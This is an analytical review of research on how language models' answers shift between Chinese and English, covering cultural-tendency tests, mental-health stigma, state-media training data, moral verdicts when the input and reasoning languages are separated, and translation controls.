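A model might choose differently in Chinese because Chinese text reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote it. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang argued for a broad version of this idea in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They reported that both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese, and more independent and analytic answers in English.

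These four terms come from cultural psychology. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a press release about the study, explains that people with an independent orientation put personal goals first, while people with an interdependent one care more about group norms and harmony. Analytic thinkers rely on formal logic and explain behaviour by personality, whereas holistic thinkers rely more on intuition and explain behaviour by the situation. Psychologists have found independent orientation and analytic thinking more often in Americans, and interdependent orientation and holistic thinking more often in Chinese people.

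### Seven measures and an advertising test

Lu and colleagues used four measures of social orientation and three of thinking style. As MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes, the models' tasks included rating statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and picking pairs of overlapping circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues. When prompted in Chinese rather than English, the models picked circles with more overlap and gave higher probabilities to unlikely changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults.

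*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives an item from the logic measure. Its premises are that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and its conclusion is that cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is false because the first premise is false. The models rejected the logic more often in Chinese than in English, which Lu and colleagues count as holistic thinking.

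But rejecting a valid argument is also a mistake, so a model that reasoned less well in Chinese would produce the same result. A translation of the question that sounded more like "Does this make sense?" than "Does this follow?" would also produce it.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects are medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards don't transfer well to language models. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ. Lu and colleagues ran each measure 100 times per language on each model, at temperature 0, so the spread in their data comes from repeated runs of one model. If a model averaged 5.0 in English and 5.1 in Chinese on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, d would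 be 1. Psychologists call anything above 0.8 large, but no user would notice a difference of a tenth of a point.

The advertising test most resembles a request for advice. Lu and colleagues asked which slogan an insurance company should use: "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" or "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". GPT-4 favoured the first when asked in English and the second when asked in Chinese. This difference would matter to a company, but it may be good advice, since someone who asks about a slogan in Chinese is probably selling to Chinese speakers.

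When instructed in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the models gave answers closer to the ones they gave in Chinese.

### A reply with eight models

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used 4 to 12 items for most measures, and did not release the items. The small number of items is the most serious problem, because one oddly translated puzzle in a set of four logic puzzles could produce much of the difference between languages, and running it 100 times would not correct the translation.

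Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 items per experiment and gave them, at temperature 0, to four models from American companies and four from Chinese companies. The models had to give a reason for each answer.

| Subject | Items per language | Average difference, Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a social situation will improve (0 to 1) | 60 | +0.005 | DeepSeek V3 (+0.025), Qwen3 (+0.015) |
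| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 30 | +0.02 | Qwen3 (+0.57), GPT-4.1 (−0.18), ERNIE 4.5 (−0.18) |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 30 | 0.00 | None |
| Future of a relationship (1 to 7) | 30 | 0.00 | Kimi K2 (−0.30), GPT-4.1 (+0.23) |

The average differences between the two languages are close to zero. On the logical arguments, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages 87% to 93% of the time, so translation changed only two to four answers in 30. In the first experiment, adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the ratings by 0.165, about 30 times as much as changing the language did.

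Still, "almost no effect" describes the averages better than it describes the individual models. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment show a significant difference, while chance alone would produce one or two. The differences point in both directions, so they cancel out in the average. Qwen3 shifts by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, which is not trivial.

### How much the reply settles

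*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the reply, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. That seems too dismissive, but the reply is not an exact replication. Sun and Wang used new items and newer versions of both original models. They also asked the models for reasons, though this may have mattered less than it appears because the output format put the score before the reasoning.

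The instructions are a bigger difference. The sample prompt included instructions not to assume unstated details such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked evidence, which would make any cultural tendency harder to see. In the experiment on causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang say they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this experiment could easily miss an effect of language alone. In the first experiment, which stands in for the scales of collectivism, Sun and Wang asked whether situations such as a conflict between two people would improve, which is quite different from asking whether individuals should stick with their group.

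So the reply gives good reason to doubt that the tendencies are general, but it does not show that the original results were wrong for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5.

A third experiment, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), stayed closer to the original design. It ran each task 100 times per language on GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, at temperature 1. When the models rated possible causes of an employee's lateness, Chinese prompts raised the ratings for collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale. The shift was in the predicted direction but small.

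In another task, the models chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, go together. East Asians are more likely than Americans to pair the seagull with the sky, by relationship, rather than with the dog, by category. The average score for relational pairing was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), and Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language. But ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. Given the averages, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, a shift of similar size in the predicted direction. Language therefore had a considerable effect on both models, but the two shifts cancelled out in the average. The result contradicts the idea that Chinese brings out the same attitude in every model.

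Newer models show similar results when giving personal advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models to advise users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. The prompts stated the user's country in both English and the local language. Switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist on a five-point scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. These results pool several languages, and the two significant shifts are borderline after allowing for the testing of three models.

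### "This" and "that"

If models absorb cultural habits along with a language, those habits may show in how they use very common words. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tested how people and models understand "this" and "that". In one scene, two people stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One person says "Eat that plate of fruit", and the question is which plates remain afterwards.

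When readers took the speaker's role, 81.5% of English speakers took "that" to mean the far plate, answering that the near and middle plates remained. Only 52% of Chinese speakers did so, and 44.5% answered as if the near plate were gone. However, Chinese speakers were better at adopting the other person's point of view.

Wang and colleagues conclude that five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no such cultural differences. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Pro best. When the researchers grouped its answers by which end of the table each answer referred to, its English and Chinese results differed by at most 6 percentage points in any of the four conditions. The conclusion fits DeepSeek V3.1 much less well. In one condition, 44% of its English runs but 2% of its Chinese runs gave the answer that the two end plates remained. It chose "all of the above" in 40% of English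 runs and 68% of Chinese runs.

The models did not reproduce the human differences, but their answers sometimes differed between the two languages. It is also hard to detect cultural differences with this test when a model fails the basic task. Hardly any people chose "all of the above", which makes no sense once someone has eaten a plate of fruit, but most of the models chose it often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may reason in an English-oriented way even when they answer in Chinese. Testing this would require an experiment that separates the language of the question from the language of the reasoning.

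### Mental health, where a shift could affect a user

The evidence for a consistent direction is stronger in a narrower field, mental health stigma. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B questionnaires psychologists use to measure stigma. They translated the items by hand, checked them by back-translation and asked each item 100 times in each language. Higher scores mean more stigma.

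| Questionnaire | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame about seeking help (1 to 5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes of health workers (1 to 5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Reactions to people in short case descriptions (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Negative views of depression (1 to 6) | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
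| What most people think of depression (1 to 6) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Negative views of mental illness (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| What most people think of mental illness (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Thirteen of the 14 comparisons show more stigma in Chinese, and 12 did when Xu and Hu repeated the test at temperature 1. The differences are at most about half a point. Two of the questionnaires ask what most people believe, so higher scores in Chinese on those might just accurately describe Chinese society, but that can't explain the higher scores on the others.

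Wording could explain some of the difference between answers in Chinese and English. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rate humans and AI. On two traits, productivity and emotional perceptiveness, the models rated humans and AI differently only in English. These were also the two traits whose Chinese terms had changed meaning in translation. The Chinese word for "productive", for example, stressed efficiency instead of output.

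Xu and Hu also gave the models two practical tasks, the first of which was to detect stigmatizing remarks in conversations between a user and a chatbot. GPT-4o found 46.6% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 found 54.7% and 44.1%. False alarms were about equally rare in both languages. A moderation system built on Qwen3 would therefore miss noticeably more in Chinese. One could not have predicted Qwen3's larger drop from the questionnaires, because GPT-4o's scores changed more than Qwen3's on most of them.

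In the second task, the models judged whether the writer of a social media post had minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. GPT-4o's judgements seem to have shifted towards milder ratings in Chinese rather than just become less accurate, because it also rated fewer posts too high in Chinese than in English. With a second translation method, the differences between languages were in broadly the same direction but varied in size. Neither model was a good judge of depression in either language, as both were right less than half the time.

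Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested something closer to advice. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that a friend could not concentrate and had no energy, and asked how likely they would be to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese.

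That is a large gap for a user, and it is harder to defend than the choice of a slogan because the friend has the same symptoms in both languages. But it comes from a single message, and repeated runs added little information because DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 Chinese runs. Jia and colleagues had two bilingual speakers check the translation but did not test a second wording in either language.

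### State-controlled media in the training data

None of these experiments shows where a difference between languages comes from, but there is better evidence for political answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one way that text written under government control influences a model's answers.

CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, contains 3.1 million documents with passages that match Chinese state-coordinated media, or 1.64% of its Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share is as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that they were trained on such text.

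Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, further on state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Osmonbekov (2026) gives an example from a version trained on 64,000 documents in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article for *Fortune*. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, and the retrained one described China as democratic.

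Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news moved the answers further than other Chinese text did. This comparison is important because any extra Chinese text might change a model trained mostly on English.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. Human raters, who did not know which language an answer came from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. In a separate test, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. These results fit the explanation, but the causal evidence is only for Llama.

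Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, can also change a model's attitude towards China. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training. The models had to choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1, even in English. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China, but on average the shift was not significantly larger than before post-training.

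The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model may pick up associations from its training text that appear in a forced choice between two countries only after post-training has changed how it answers. Bladon and Bent accept that the earlier versions may have had hidden preferences of this kind.

### Why this does not explain choices about risk

In the lotteries, GPT-4o was more cautious about Nanjing in Chinese, but what it had read in Chinese is a less convincing explanation here. State media promotes a position on China's leaders and repeats it in nearly the same words across many sites, and there is no obvious equivalent for a choice between a certain 800 and a gamble.

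All four commercial models for which Osmonbekov gives figures were more favourable to China's government in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from the same material. But choices about risk, such as those in Zhou and colleagues' investment study, moved in both directions.

The more general idea could still be right, since Chinese writing about savings, careers or gambling may well express attitudes to risk. To test it, researchers could train an open model further on such writing, train a copy on unrelated Chinese text, and give both the same lotteries in Chinese and English. The nearest existing comparison is between Qwen-14B and FinQwen, a version with extra training on financial text. In Chinese, FinQwen chose the cautious option 65 times out of 200, compared with 52 for Qwen-14B. That difference could easily be due to chance, and without a copy trained on other text, nobody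 can tell whether the financial content contributed to it.

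## Moral verdicts and personal advice when the languages of question and reasoning are separated

Translating a prompt from English into Chinese usually changes the text the model reads, the language it reasons in and the language it answers in. Comparing the two answers can't show which of these changes mattered. Zhou and colleagues' investment test has this problem in addition to lacking repeat runs. Developers need to know the cause to choose a fix. If a model misreads Chinese questions, a better translation may help, but if it judges differently when it reasons in Chinese, a developer could let it read Chinese and reason in English.

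In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of the question and the language of reasoning separately. They took 847 English stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions, and translated each set into the other language. They then told models which language to reason in and had them judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly.

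This gives four conditions. The grid shows how often GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, judged the narrator wrong in the stories of Chinese origin:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40.4% | 32.5% |
| Story in Chinese | 37.8% | 31.4% |

Switching to Chinese reasoning lowers the share by 7.9 and 6.4 points (across the rows), or 7.2 on average. Switching to a Chinese story lowers it by 2.6 and 1.1 points (down the columns), or 1.9 on average.

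Nine models completed all four conditions: GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, Grok-4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. Four others ran only in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

Li and colleagues report that, on the Reddit stories, the average shift across the nine models was 7.2 points from the reasoning language and 3.5 points from the story language. On the Chinese stories, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points, respectively. In both sets, the reasoning language therefore accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two shifts.

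The published results for each model don't reproduce that ratio. On average, the reasoning language shifts verdicts by 11.3 points and the question language by 7.2 for the Reddit stories, compared with 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. Some of the Reddit figures also contradict each other. Grok-4's share of "wrong" verdicts moves by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but a separate table shows that 12% of the model's verdicts change, which is impossible if both cover the same stories. The reasoning language has the larger average effect in every version of the figures, but its exact share is uncertain.

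### Single verdicts depend on the story's language too

These are net shifts, and counting individual verdicts gives different results. On the Reddit stories, changing only the story's language changed 18.3% of verdicts on average, and changing only the reasoning language changed 17.8%. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%.

The language of the story thus changes at least as many verdicts as the language of reasoning, but in both directions. Reasoning in Chinese more consistently makes verdicts more lenient. In a follow-up analysis of the Reddit stories, 68% of the verdicts that changed when the reasoning switched from English to Chinese went from "wrong" to "not wrong". Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so their results don't show how often verdicts would change if the same prompt were repeated. Random variation may explain more of the story-language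 changes, because they are more balanced.

One changed verdict concerns a couple who lost their apartment to their child's medical debts and moved in with the wife's sister. The sister asked them to stop showering together because it made her husband uncomfortable. The all-English verdict was that she was wrong to impose an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. The all-Chinese verdict was that she was not wrong, because homeowners may set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

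Li and colleagues chose such cases because they were striking, so the second explanation, which seems to reflect a different set of values, may not be typical. They also estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority influenced each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across the four conditions, but the overall severity of the verdicts changed. On average, the models seem to have applied similar priorities more leniently in Chinese.

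### The instruction changed more than the reasoning

Li and colleagues changed the reasoning language by telling the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and requiring all its output to be in Chinese. The experiment therefore separates the language of the question from that of the reasoning and answer, but it doesn't separate the language of the reasoning from that of the answer. The prompt also gives the model a persona.

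When Ernie 4.5 read the Chinese stories in Chinese, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it judged the narrator wrong in 43.6% of cases under that instruction and 31.5% under the instruction to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain this 12-point difference if that language did not change, but the persona or the language of the final explanation might.

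Ernie also raises the average effect considerably. Among the six models that followed the English instruction at least 94% of the time, the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 5.2 points and the story language by 3.5. The reasoning language's share of the total therefore falls from two thirds to about 59%.

In a small follow-up, three models were asked to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. With only 30 stories, the drops for Qwen and Claude each amount to about one verdict, so this test provides little evidence of how much of the effect an instruction can remove.

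### Could translation errors be the cause?

Translation errors probably did not cause the reasoning-language effect. When models read the original, untranslated Chinese stories, the average shift between reasoning in Chinese and reasoning in English was still 5.6 points.

Translation could more easily have caused the effect of the story's language. Li and colleagues offer several checks, of uneven quality:

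- **Human review.** Two bilingual members of the team read a random sample and judged that the meaning and moral framing had survived. They do not report the sample's size or any error rate.
- **Similarity scores.** Software rated the similarity between original and translation at 0.71 on average for the Reddit stories and 0.79 for the Chinese ones, where 1 is the maximum. Good translations can score low, as when "frenemy" becomes the Chinese slang for "plastic sister" (0.43). But a score that misses good translations is also weak evidence that the others are equivalent.
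- **Effect sizes.** Translation changed the average ratings of the stories' moral content by less than 0.025 standard deviations, which Li and colleagues contrast with observed effects above 1.6. The 1.6 is the wrong comparison, because it measures how much more lenient the models were than human judges. The shift between all-English and all-Chinese versions was 0.64. An average near zero also can't rule out errors that push single verdicts in opposite directions.

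Another problem with the Reddit translations is that Li and colleagues asked the translating model to adapt the stories culturally where appropriate. In one example, it changed YouTube to the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message to a WeChat link. Such changes suggest that the events happened in China, so a model that applies Chinese family norms may be interpreting the story correctly.

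A repeat with Google Translate, using eight models and the Reddit stories, is more convincing. The reasoning language shifted verdicts by an average of 7.8 points and the story language by 3.4. Ernie again accounted for much of this, and the averages without it are 4.9 and 2.9. The shift from all-English to all-Chinese shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, so the choice of translator may still matter, but this change is too uncertain to interpret either way.

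### Sending English through Chinese and back

Another approach is to measure the noise that translation adds and subtract it. Lai (2026) did this in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, in which four language models debated 71 motions in six languages and software scored how closely each new argument resembled an earlier one in the same debate. Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones on a scale with a maximum of 1.

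The software might simply rate Chinese sentences as more alike, so Lai translated the Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and scored them again. Machine translation can also change how alike arguments look, so as a control, Lai translated the English debates on the same motions into Chinese and back.

| Comparison on 30 motions | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Original Chinese minus original English | +0.047 |
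| Chinese translated into English, minus original English | +0.009 |
| Round-trip English minus original English | −0.006 |
| Chinese translated into English, minus round-trip English | +0.014 |

The round trip made the English debates look slightly less repetitive, so translation had probably hidden part of the difference. After this correction, about 30% of the original gap remains. The correction may be a little too large because the English text was translated twice and the Chinese text only once. If each translation had the same effect, the remaining gap would be about 0.011. With two other scoring programs, Lai found remaining gaps of 0.003 and 0.015.

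### The same control for a gain and loss problem

Lai's control applies to text that models wrote, but it works for prompts too. An experimenter would prepare three versions of the disease problem, each in a gain frame and a loss frame: the original English, the English after a trip through Chinese and back, and the Chinese. In an invented example, the shares of safe choices might be:

| Version | Gain frame | Loss frame | Wording gap |
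|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Round-trip English | 76% | 46% | 30 |
| Chinese | 70% | 52% | 18 |

A direct comparison would suggest that Chinese reduces the wording gap by 22 points. However, the round trip through Chinese alone reduces it by 10, even though the model still reads English, which leaves 12 points that the language itself might explain. The round trip may have changed "200 people will be saved" to "200 people can be saved", which makes the safe option sound less certain. Such a comparison needs about 350 runs per prompt, so the whole experiment would take about 2,100 runs.

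The control can miss errors that disappear when the Chinese is translated back into English. For example, a Chinese sentence that leaves the time of an event unclear may come back as good English because the translator guesses "will". It would be sensible to have a bilingual reader compare the frames in two independent Chinese translations. Testing both frames in each cell of Li and colleagues' grid would take eight prompts and show whether the gap depends on the language of the problem or of the reasoning.

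### Five routes to personal advice

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026) includes a round-trip control for actual choices. The researchers took 600 English questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. The eight models that answered were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

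In one task, a model had to recommend confrontation (raising the issue directly), redirection (a less direct approach, such as mediation or reframing) or disengagement (stepping back). The percentages, averaged over models and languages, were:

| Route | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 |
| Round-trip English question | 35.4 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
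| Question in the other language, answer in English | 30.1 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8 | 57.6 | 13.5 |
| English question, native-speaker persona | 32.3 | 53.4 | 14.3 |

The round trip hardly changed the recommendations, but asking and answering in the other language lowered confrontation by 6.6 points compared with the round trip. Most of that drop, 5.3 points, appeared when only the question was in the other language.

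This result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that the reasoning language caused a larger shift, mainly because the two experiments test different things. In every route here, the final instruction was in English and the model replied with one of three English labels, so the language of the answer had little chance to affect the choice.

The differences were larger for some languages and models. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese together, confrontation fell from 33.0% after the round trip to 23.0% in the native-language route. For Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over all 12 languages, it fell from 38.4% to 19.3%, while for one of the Gemma models it fell only from 26.1% to 25.5%. All these differences are net shifts.

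The round trip also misses some translation errors. The researchers generated 32 translations of each question and favoured those that came back into English most faithfully and consistently. For a question about asking one's parents to respect one's privacy, this procedure chose a Korean translation with the plain word for "parents" and a blunt verb ending over a politer one with the respectful word. English does not mark this difference, so both versions come back as much the same sentence, but the difference could matter for advice about confronting one's parents.

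### A service that translates behind the scenes

A company serving Korean users could translate each question into English, have a model answer it, and translate the answer back. The round-trip results suggest that these users would get roughly the same recommendations as English speakers. Across the study's four language groups, confrontation rates ranged from 33.0% to 37.2% with round-trip translation, compared with 23.0% to 34.1% when the models worked in the users' own languages.

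Translation therefore makes advice more uniform by making it more like the English advice. We don't know whether this is an improvement, because the researchers did not ask speakers of these languages which advice they would prefer. The forum questions may also reflect the concerns of English speakers.

Adding "You are a native Korean speaker" to an English prompt does not make the model give the same advice as it does in Korean. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 worked in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, and chose redirection. With the persona, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility, and chose confrontation.

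The route also affected how much practical help the written advice contained, such as planning what to say or anticipating the consequences. GPT-4o rated this help. Compared with answers to the original English questions, the average score was 0.09 standard deviations lower after the round trip, 0.54 lower when the models worked in the other language, and 0.98 lower with the persona.

Users who write in their own language may therefore get less practical advice, but translation could account for some of the difference. The researchers translated the native-language answers into English before scoring them, while the English answers needed no translation. Lai's control, translating the English answers into each language and back, would show how much detail translation removes. A company using a translation service would lose that detail too, since its users read a translated answer.

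### English-like states inside the models

A model may also, in a sense, translate without being asked. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) looked for English in the internal states of four open models while the models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and a final step converts the last layer's internal state into a probability for each possible token. A technique called the logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there.

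When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before it produced the French ones. This did not happen for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words that Gemma 2 generated, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23. Of the four, only Aya 23 had Mandarin among its listed training languages.

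The logit lens shows only that an English word was the closest label for an internal state, not that the model used it. Schut and colleagues therefore also changed the states directly. They computed the difference between a model's states for contrasting words or sentences, such as "love" and "hate", and added it to the model's states as it wrote, to push the text towards a topic. This generally worked better when the difference came from English text, even if the model was writing in another language, which is good evidence that the English-like states influence the output.

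Other researchers think the states represent concepts that all languages share but that lie closer to English words. If that were right, Schut and colleagues point out, English text should have no advantage in steering. They also cite work in which models trained heavily on Japanese passed through Japanese-like states, so a model trained mostly on Chinese may not work through English at all.

On either view, a model's choices should agree more across languages than if it kept a separate set of concepts for each. If "die" and its Chinese equivalent lead to nearly the same internal state, a loss frame should have a similar effect in both languages. But the agreement need not be complete, because many words do not pass through English and the internal states keep a language-specific component. That component could affect how cautious or lenient a model is, even if it understands the facts identically.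 The advice study fits this weaker prediction. Most recommendations stayed in similar proportions across languages, but Korean, Japanese and Chinese questions still led to less confrontation than the same questions after a round trip.

Schut and colleagues did not measure whether the models made the same choices in different languages. A simple test, suggested by their results, would be to give all four models the same decision problems in English and Mandarin. If English-like states produce agreement, Gemma 2 should have a lower translation change rate than Aya 23 after subtracting same-prompt disagreement. The test would need to check that both models understand the Mandarin problems, because Gemma 2 had the least multilingual training and might change its answers because it misread them.
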